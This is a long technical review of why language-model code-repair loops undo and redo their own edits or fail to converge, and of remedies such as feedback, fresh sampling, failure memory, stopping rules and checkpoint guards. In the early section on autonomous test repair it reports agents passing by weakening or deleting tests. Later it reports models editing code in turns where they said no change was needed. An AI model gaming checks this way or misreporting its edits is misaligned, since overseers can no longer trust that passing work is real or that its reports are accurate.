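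The larger model broke 34 programs after old reports and 4 after current ones, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is less certain that the outdated content itself caused the harm, because the model also broke 17 programs after irrelevant text, and the difference between 17 and 34 did not remain significant. Some of the harm may come from giving the model any long text that prompts it to edit.

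### Loops that fail without going in circles

A loop can also run for a long time without returning to an earlier state. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a system of language-model agents that wrote and repaired tests for the user interface of a business application. The tests covered ten groups of scenarios, and the system produced 300 reports over 126 days.

Three of the ten groups never passed all tests, but none of them is a documented undo-redo loop. Two show no retries. The third accounts for 113 reports, with up to 16 retries, and in every report the model failed to produce code that the system could run. Two of the seven groups that passed all tests did so by making a test easier or deleting it.

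Some of the failures came from the environment rather than the tests. Page timeouts or similar faults appeared in 120 reports. If a page doesn't load, the model can keep rewriting a correct test without ever making it pass. A programmer who sees a loop that doesn't stop should therefore check whether it is repeating the same changes before looking for the cause of a cycle.

### Why a loop returns to an earlier state

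Undo-redo loops have several causes, each of which could also affect the three talks.

| Cause | Example with the three talks |
|---|---|
| The model misreads a rule | It takes "A comes before B" to mean that A must be in slot 1 |
| The rules contradict each other | The organiser has also banned C from slot 4, so no schedule is valid |
| The model has no memory | It sees only the current schedule and the latest report |
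| The evidence is out of date | The schedule is already 2, 3, 4, but an old report of a clash makes the model move A back |
| The model doesn't recognise its own edit | A is already in slot 2, but the model believes the move failed, so it restores the old schedule and starts again |

Contradictory rules can cause a loop even without a language model. ESLint, a program that finds faults in JavaScript code, can correct some of them automatically in several passes. ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …* describes one rule that removes a trailing comma and another that puts it back in the next pass. In another example from ESLint (2025), one rule forbids semicolons at the end of a statement and another requires them. ESLint applies both rules exactly as written, so a better understanding of each rule would not help. Since March 2025, ESLint has warned users when it detects such a loop.

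The same thing can happen with instructions in ordinary language. Bondarchuk, in *I Let Agents Write My Code*, describes a specification in which two sections gave contradictory instructions about where some logic belonged. One agent wrote code that followed the first section, and a second agent rejected it for violating the other. When the first agent switched designs, the second rejected the new code for violating the first section. This went on for four rounds before Bondarchuk noticed the contradiction. A model may also respond to contradictory rules by dropping one of them, as Sarkar found when the only feedback was that the solver had found no answer.

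A cycle can continue when the model has no record of the repairs it has already tried. The model may lose information even within a single session. In an old forum post, *Fixing Trailing spaces and Newline required at end of file*, a user told a coding agent to leave some spacing errors alone, but a few steps later it was trying to fix them again.

Another user reported a loop in *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*. A forum reply based on the logs explains that the model had not detected that its edits had already taken effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around a model can cause this kind of error. The software may replace every match in a file when the edit was intended to change only one, or shorten a long output so that it omits a failed test. The model then bases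 its next edit on incorrect information about the program.

These posts show that such loops occur, but not how common they are or which cause is most frequent.

### Missing information or missing understanding?

A programmer can remove most of these causes by giving the model better information, such as the full set of rules, a current report and a record of earlier attempts. If the loop then ends, the model probably lacked information. If it continues, the model may not understand the rule, but it might also understand the rule and be unable to find a valid answer, or recognise a bad edit and make it anyway.

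To help distinguish these possibilities, the programmer could separately show the model a range of schedules and ask which are valid and which rule each invalid one breaks. If it keeps making the same mistake about one rule on new examples, it probably misunderstands that rule. If it judges every schedule correctly but keeps moving A back and forth, it understands the rules but isn't applying them when it makes repairs.

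Another test is to replace the checker's report with one from a different attempt. If the model does equally well with the wrong report, it is probably not using the information. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared true and mismatched error messages in formal theorem proving, using one Qwen model and one DeepSeek model. Neither model did clearly better with feedback-based repair than with fresh samples. For DeepSeek, the highest success rate after 64 attempts came from a history with mismatched messages, though the difference from fresh samples could be due to chance.

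Gao and colleagues' results are more mixed. When Qwen2.5-14B started with a wrong program, it repaired 120 of 135 with a current report, 119 with irrelevant text and 126 with no report, so the report gave no apparent benefit. But when it started with a correct program, it broke 4 with a current report and 17 with irrelevant text. The model seems to have benefited from being told that its program passed, even if it gained little from details of the failures.

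In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a second model with access to nearly complete correct answers wrote feedback on each failed attempt, but the models that received it still failed to correct some of their mistakes. Missing information can't fully explain these failures, but they don't prove that the models misunderstood the feedback, since a model may understand a correction and still apply it incorrectly.

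In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap between judgement and action. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, faulty Python programs with an instruction that blamed the wrong part of the code. The models usually recognised that the instruction was wrong when asked about it separately, but when asked to repair the program, they often followed it and caused more errors. In most of these tests, the models did little or no reasoning before answering, which may have widened the gap.

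### Evidence from newer models

Coding agents no longer all struggle to make several coordinated changes, which the three talks require. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested agents on 404 bugs that each required edits in at least two places. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 fixed 92.8% of them, Codex with GPT-5 fixed 87.4%, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 43.1%, and Qwen Code with a smaller Qwen model fixed 27.0%. On average, the two weaker agents left more tests failing than when they started, while the two stronger ones left fewer.

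Newer models also differ in how well they use a checker's reports. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), models wrote code together with a proof that it met a specification. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over many rounds of repair in two of the proof systems. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gained little from repair and did better with fresh samples.

Jaiswal and colleagues had models repair programs without outside instructions for up to five rounds, using the latest failed test each time. Most successful repairs came in the first two rounds. After that, the models tended to return to the same places and make similar changes. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the models' own reasoning, not to harder remaining problems. But problems that remain unsolved after two rounds are likely to be harder than average for that model, which could also explain the slowdown.

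*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) directly measured undoing and redoing in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models worked as coding agents, with their session history kept. A simulated user asked them ten times in a row to improve a program's structure, without saying what was wrong with it. The 50 short programs in the main test were already clean, so a good agent should have stopped early.

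| Model | Parts added and later removed, per program | Parts removed and later restored, per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.8 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | not stated |

All five models removed parts, such as classes or methods, that they had added earlier, so having a memory does not prevent a model from undoing its own work. They restored deleted parts much less often. Each Claude model did so about once in 50 programs, while GPT-5.4-mini did so more than once per program. The count does not include lines that changed back and forth inside a method.

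When Jiang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 on one small program, higher settings led to more undoing and redoing. Models also often resumed editing after they had stopped. Opus 4.8 first left a program unchanged in the third round on average, but in later rounds it changed almost seven times as many lines as the original program contained.

Jiang and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 edited the code in 24% of the turns in which it said no change was needed, and in 72% of such turns on a set of larger student programs. These figures may overstate how often the model contradicted itself, because a keyword search identified the statements and could have included turns in which the model made one last edit and then said that nothing more was needed.

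The user in this study kept asking for changes without ever stating a rule that an answer could satisfy. The models may have recognized that the code was good and edited it because the user asked. The results are therefore better evidence of excessive compliance than of failure to understand a rule.

Deleted lines of code also return in systems that have a checker. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs in which models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly changed programs and a separate evaluator scored the results. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the run. Not all of this was wasted work, since these systems explore several versions of a program and may have good reason to restore an old line.

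Gupta and colleagues distinguish a useful return from a loss of progress by comparing each version of a program with known correct solutions. They measure the share of a correct repair that is still missing, and count any rise above the lowest share so far as backtracking. In the three-talks example, the share starts at 1 and falls to 2/3 when A moves to slot 2. When A moves back, the share returns to 1, which is a backtrack of 1/3. Moving B and then C instead would have reduced it to 1/3 and then to 0. The measure detects progress that a count of broken rules misses, but it requires a known solution, so it is more useful for studying loops than for controlling them.

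Gupta and colleagues used this measure on runs from 38 models. But none of these studies isolates misunderstanding as the cause of undo-redo loops in frontier models. To do that, researchers would need to give the models consistent rules, an exact checker, current reports and a full history. They would then count how often each model returned to an earlier state, and ask it separately whether that state obeyed the rules.

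## What gets a repair loop to converge or to stop

A repair loop converges when it reaches an answer that passes and keeps it. The most obvious remedy is to tell the model why each attempt failed, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works better than asking again. Other remedies change what the loop stores, what it may overwrite and when it stops.

### Does it help to say what went wrong?

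Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds and used an exact checker to judge the answers. In some runs, the model had up to 15 rounds and saw its earlier answers, along with feedback that listed every error, gave only the first error, or indicated only that the answer was wrong. In other runs, it received just the original question each time, without its earlier answers or any feedback.

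| Task | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Block-stacking | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Block-stacking with disguised names | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

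Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound checker. They allowed more fresh samples than repairs because the prompt for a fresh sample never grows, so each one uses fewer tokens.

Ordinary block-stacking doesn't fit this conclusion. Telling the model its first error raised success from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh samples achieved, possibly because a block plan is a sequence, so the first error shows how much of the plan the model can keep. In graph colouring, one pair of clashing points reveals little about the rest.

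Gundawar and colleagues also found that feedback helped. When GPT-4o-mini scheduled meetings in their LLM-Modulo loop, it did consistently worse if told only that a time didn't work than if given all the complaints. Giving it only the first complaint worked about as well as giving it all of them. In neither study did a complete list of errors clearly improve on the first error alone.

Feedback should help most when it contains information the model could not have inferred from the prompt. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes and repairs code, with and without the tests in the first prompt. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and by 871% when it didn't, because the feedback then showed what the program had to do. After that, the two versions improved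 at similar rates. Much of an apparent gain from repair can therefore come from information that a better first prompt would have included.

User feedback can supply information that is harder to put in the first prompt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a user's complaint. On 1,000 realistic examples, the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

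### Repairs against fresh samples

A fair test compares repairs with fresh samples at the same budget. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-4 on programming problems. The model's pass rate was 5% higher with ten drafts and one repair of each than with the same number of fresh samples, but 3% lower with two drafts and ten repairs of each. More drafts increase the chance that one is close to correct.

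Olausson and colleagues also found that GPT-4's explanations of its errors were a weak point. Replacing them with human programmers' explanations raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Gundawar and colleagues later found that variety also helped. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several schedules per round instead of one raised its success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, though the program had more schedules to check.

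GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer experiments have separated the effects more carefully. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. In the placebo runs, the model saw its failed program and was told it was wrong, but got no details.

| What the model saw after a failure | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
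|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Adding the test output to the bare notice had no measurable effect, and seeing the failed program made the two smaller models less likely to succeed. Verma attributes the decline to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh samples. The effect also appeared in a second family of models. It was weaker in models whose first attempts were better, presumably because a good draft is a better starting point.

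The conclusion depends on the comparison. The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks without retries, and if that were the baseline instead of fresh samples, feedback would appear to add 12 percentage points.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared up to four repairs with five fresh samples on the 164 HumanEval tasks. Most of the models were larger.

| Model | With repairs | With fresh samples |
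|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

This fits Verma's finding that repair becomes more competitive as models improve, but the evidence is weak because the 70B model's lead is four problems and the repairs used temperature 0 while the fresh samples used 0.8. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but that comparison favours repair because the repair loop stopped at its first success, while fresh sampling drew five samples for every problem. When Verma let both methods stop early, fresh sampling used fewer tokens.

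The type of error also matters. In Arimbur's tests, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. The error message includes the undefined name, but a wrong result doesn't show which step caused it. Arimbur suggests repairing undefined names and drawing fresh samples for wrong results, but did not test a loop that does this. A wrong result can also mean that the model misunderstood the task. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which repair did worse than fresh samples on programming contests for this reason.

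Asking for a diagnosis before the repair may help stronger models. A prompt that first asked for the cause of the error raised the success rate of Arimbur's 70B model by 12.2 points over two repairs, compared with 6.7 for a plain request. The 8B model gained 11.6 points with the diagnosis prompt and 9.8 with the plain one. Scores for the same model varied by a few points between runs, so the 8B model's 1.8-point difference may be noise.

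### Models that reason before they answer

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. It used the 32 programming problems that the models had failed most often and allowed ten attempts at each, with all earlier programs and feedback in the prompt. The reasoning models kept improving, while the others often levelled off after one or two rounds.

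After a wrong result in Python, DeepSeek-R1's next program passed more tests 60% of the time, and o4-mini's 52%. The rates for the other two models were 29% and 24%. All four were poor at fixing programs that exceeded the time limit, which usually requires a different algorithm.

These results suggest that reasoning models make better use of feedback, but the study did not compare repairs with fresh samples. Zhang and Kothari selected problems that the models had already failed, so another attempt without feedback would probably have produced some of the improvement.

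*Feedback Friction* compared kinds of feedback over ten rounds. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% when a stronger model that had the solution explained its errors, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. A real checker rarely has the solution, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller. Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning also left some errors uncorrected despite the detailed feedback, but the paper compared kinds of feedback only on Llama models. Neither study therefore shows whether a reasoning model gains more from an error message than from another attempt.

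### Remembering what has failed

Gundawar and colleagues tested whether memory helps by adding earlier failed schedules to GPT-4o-mini's prompt and running the loop for up to 50 rounds. Success rose with the number of schedules, but adding more than about ten made little difference. Including the errors reported for each schedule had no significant effect. Removing duplicates from the list made the results worse, perhaps because repetition steers the model away from a failed schedule more strongly.

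This seems to conflict with Verma's finding that including failed attempts in the prompt does harm. One difference is that Gundawar and colleagues used temperature 0, at which an unchanged prompt tends to produce the same answer. Adding earlier failures changes the prompt and so can produce a different answer, whereas Verma's fresh samples already varied at random. A calendar also has few possible meeting times, so ruling out ten of them narrows the choice far more than ruling out ten programs does.

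Deleting an invalid option from the prompt can work better than reminding the model that it failed. In one Travel Planner example, the model chose a Los Angeles studio with a seven-night minimum stay for a five-day visit. No valid plan could include that studio, so the program removed it from the data in later prompts. With such deletions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 12.2% to 12.7%.

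A solver can safely remove a value from a domain only if that value can't be part of any valid answer. For example, a hotel room that exceeds the budget only when combined with an expensive flight has to stay in the domain.

Tabu search, an optimisation method that Fred Glover introduced in the 1980s, uses memory to escape from cycles. It moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one, even if the new one is no better, but keeps a list of recent states that it may not revisit. This is enough to break the loop with the three talks.

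| Schedule (A, B, C) | Broken rule | Smallest repairs | Repair made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A may not take slot 1 | Move A to 2 | Move A to 2 |
| 2, 2, 3 | A must come before B | Move A back to 1 (banned) or B to 3 | Move B to 3 |
| 2, 3, 3 | B must come before C | Move B back to 2 (banned) or C to 4 | Move C to 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | None | None needed | Stop |

Here the list only has to hold the previous schedule, but longer cycles require a longer list. Many versions of tabu search ban reversing a recent move instead of banning a whole state. For example, after A moves out of slot 1, it might have to stay out for several rounds. This takes less memory but can exclude a good answer that the search has never visited.

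A program can prevent repeated wrong answers by comparing each new answer with a list of rejected ones and discarding any match, which is more reliable than asking the model not to repeat itself. In *Feedback Friction*, models answering multiple-choice questions often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options after being told they were wrong. A program that crossed out each rejected option would reach the answer to a four-option question by the fourth attempt. The researchers tried rejecting repeated wrong answers and gradually raising the temperature, which improved accuracy on the tasks they tested. But rejecting repeats doesn't ensure that new answers are right, and the models still fell short of their targets.

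### When to stop trying

The simplest way to prevent an endless loop is to set a fixed limit on the number of repairs. Kiecker and colleagues tested limits of up to ten with three models and six combinations of tool and task, including code generation and translation. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh.

The best limit on repairs depended more on the tool than on the model. In a plain loop that wrote tests for Java programs, the second repair raised the number of completed tasks by 92%, and the fifth by 6%. For the version of OpenCodeInterpreter that had the tests from the start, every repair after the first added less than 1%. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the improvement from four.

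A low limit can still cut off a run that would have succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong results in its first three attempts at one of Arimbur's problems and solved it with the next repair. *PHITSBench* (2026) reports a rougher comparison on writing input files for radiation simulations. An agent with no limit solved 63 of 86 tasks, while a system with at most five repairs solved 57 and used far fewer tokens. The two systems also differed in other ways, including how much reasoning they used, so the limit may not explain the difference of six tasks.

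A program can halt the loop when the number of broken rules or failed tests stops falling, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. This rule would have ended one run in Zhang and Kothari's study early. On that problem, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit in all ten rounds and passed exactly 99.56% of the tests in nine of them.

But a stall rule can also stop a loop that is about to succeed. In the three-talk example, the tabu search breaks 1, 1, 1 and then 0 rules. A stall rule that allows two rounds without improvement would stop it at 2, 3, 3, one repair short of the answer. Kiecker and colleagues tested fixed limits, not stall rules, so their results don't show how many rounds without improvement to allow.

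Repetition is a clearer signal to stop. If a loop always makes the same repair for the same input, it can stop at the first repeated version, because continuing would only produce the same versions again. If the model samples at random or sees its earlier attempts, a repeat only warns that the loop may be stuck, and the program could draw a fresh sample instead of stopping. Verma's results suggest that this would suit small models, though Verma did not test a loop that switches between repair and fresh sampling.

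### Keeping a version that works

A loop also needs a reliable way to recognize success and stop. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the 900 recorded runs from their first experiment. A rule that stopped the loop as soon as the model declared its program finished accepted nearly every program, but 29.5% of those it accepted were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests cut this share to 2.4%. It raised the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%, because the loop continued past some wrong programs and found correct ones.

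They then tested a loop with three guards in a new experiment.

1. Each error report carries a fingerprint of the code and tests that produced it. If the fingerprint doesn't match the current version, the loop doesn't use the report.
2. A revision replaces the current program only if it passes an additional set of tests.
3. The loop keeps the last version that passed as a checkpoint and returns to it after a failed revision.

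The experiment consisted of 540 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, half of them guarded. The runs covered 27 tasks, and half of the runs started from a correct program.

| Outcome | Without guards | With guards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs that ended with an accepted, wrong program | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Runs that ended with an accepted, correct program | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

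With the guards, the number of correct programs broken by the loop fell from 13 to none, but the guards also blocked some useful repairs. The fall could be due to chance, since all 13 programs came from three tasks. Gao and colleagues had set a target in advance that required the guarded loop both to accept fewer wrong programs and to lose no more than five percentage points in its acceptance of correct ones. It missed both parts. Accepted wrong programs were too rare to show an improvement, and although the measured loss of correct ones was three points, the data were compatible with a loss of 8.5.

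If these rates held elsewhere, the guards would help on balance only when the loop starts from a correct program more than 35% of the time. They save 13 of every 135 programs that start correct and lose 7 of every 135 that start incorrect, so for a share c of correct starts, they help when 13c > 7(1 − c). They would therefore suit an agent that maintains working code better than one that starts from a broken draft.

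Gao and colleagues recommend that every reply state one of three actions: keep the program, replace it with the code supplied, or pass the problem to a person. This seems to add very little overhead. In an earlier experiment, the system recorded five broken revisions of correct programs because Qwen2.5-7B, after an up-to-date report, replied only that it was done and supplied no code. Treating those replies as "keep" would have saved all five programs.

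They also tested the guards separately on 24 bugs from real projects and compared limits of one, three, five and eight revisions. No effect was statistically significant. But only 25 of the 576 runs in the test of limits ended with an accepted, correct program, so that test had little chance of detecting a benefit.

Another precaution is to rerun earlier checks after every repair, because a report that covers only the current fault can miss damage to something that worked before. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system in which each repair triggers the whole list of checks, and the loop continues until all of them pass or a person takes over. The model cannot change the checks on its own authority. Chen and Cheng used the method to build and rebuild a project-management system with 28 checks that can block a change and about 1,300 generated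 tests. This shows that the method can work on a real project, but not how much rerunning the checks contributed.

Programmers can also have the model fix all the violations at once. The feedback experiments give little support for this, since reporting only the first error worked about as well as reporting them all. Fixing everything at once would not have helped with the three talks either, because each schedule in the cycle breaks only one rule. The prompt would also have to restate the rules that the schedule already obeys, so that the model doesn't break them while fixing the violations.

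### Turning a rejected case into a rule

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a method for writing programs automatically. A programmer supplies a partial program, a solver fills in the gap, and a verifier searches for an input on which the result is wrong. If the verifier finds one, the solver must handle that input correctly in every later attempt.

Suppose a program should return the larger of x and y, and the programmer has written "if x ? y, return x; otherwise return y", where ? can be <, = or >.

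1. The solver tries <. The verifier finds that the program returns 1 for the inputs 1 and 2, so the solver must now return 2 in that case.
2. The solver tries =, which satisfies the stored case. The verifier finds that the program returns 1 for the inputs 2 and 1, and stores this case too.
3. Only > satisfies both cases. The verifier finds no counterexample, so the program is correct for all inputs.

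The loop can't return to an earlier candidate, because each one fails a stored case. With a finite number of candidates, it must end.

A stored case rules out more candidates if someone identifies the rule behind it. Rejecting the schedule 1, 2, 3 removes one of the 64 possible schedules, while the rule that A may not take slot 1 removes 16.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) adapts the method to coding agents. Its "sketch" is a document that states the policy the program should follow. If a failure breaks a rule already in the sketch, the agent repairs the code. If the failure reveals a missing or mistaken rule, a person approves the correct output and the smallest general rule that explains it, and the agent updates both the sketch and the code. The program must then pass the new case and a selection of old ones, and a person or model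 must compare its outputs with the sketch, before the agent receives the next case.

Castle and Rubeck give the example of a timesheet correction that produces the right total by adding a new entry when the policy requires updating an existing one. A test of the total alone would accept this correction, so the loop also compares the type of operation with the approved output.

In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on an invented application, eight of 14 cases led to new rules. A version given only the approved examples passed 14 of 21 withheld cases, the version built up under the sketch passed 16, and a program rebuilt from the final sketch passed 17. All three passed the eight approved cases, so only the withheld cases showed a difference. With one model and one order of cases, a gap of two or three is weak evidence that written rules carry over to new cases better than examples do. The method also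 lacks the original's guarantee, because no verifier searches through all possible inputs.

### Taking some faults out of the loop

Some rules can be enforced without a model. A formatter, for example, is a program that applies fixed rules about spacing and layout. Running a good one a second time changes nothing. If the loop runs the formatter after every revision, the model never has to fix a trailing space. Repetition is also easier to detect, because versions that differ only in spacing become identical. This argument is based on how formatters work, not on an experiment with repair loops. Only one tool should enforce each rule, since ESLint's conflicting rules about commas and semicolons caused loops even without a model.

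Some faults need a response other than another repair. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend a design called Critique and Repair, in which fixed rules classify each failure, report it to the model and limit the number of retries. They distinguish four outcomes: a failed model call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement, and a question that the rules cannot decide. A timeout might justify repeating the same request, while a badly formatted reply needs a message about the format. In their rule engine, a request with the same name and inputs runs only once, so every retry needs its own number, and a programmer who forgets to number the retries can't create an endless loop that way.

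If the rules contradict each other, the program should pass the conflict to a person, together with an unsatisfiable core if a solver can supply one. When Castle and Rubeck's agent meets a conflict, it leaves the files unchanged and asks for clarification. For the three talks, it would ask the organiser whether to lift the ban on slot 1 for A or the ban on slot 4 for C.
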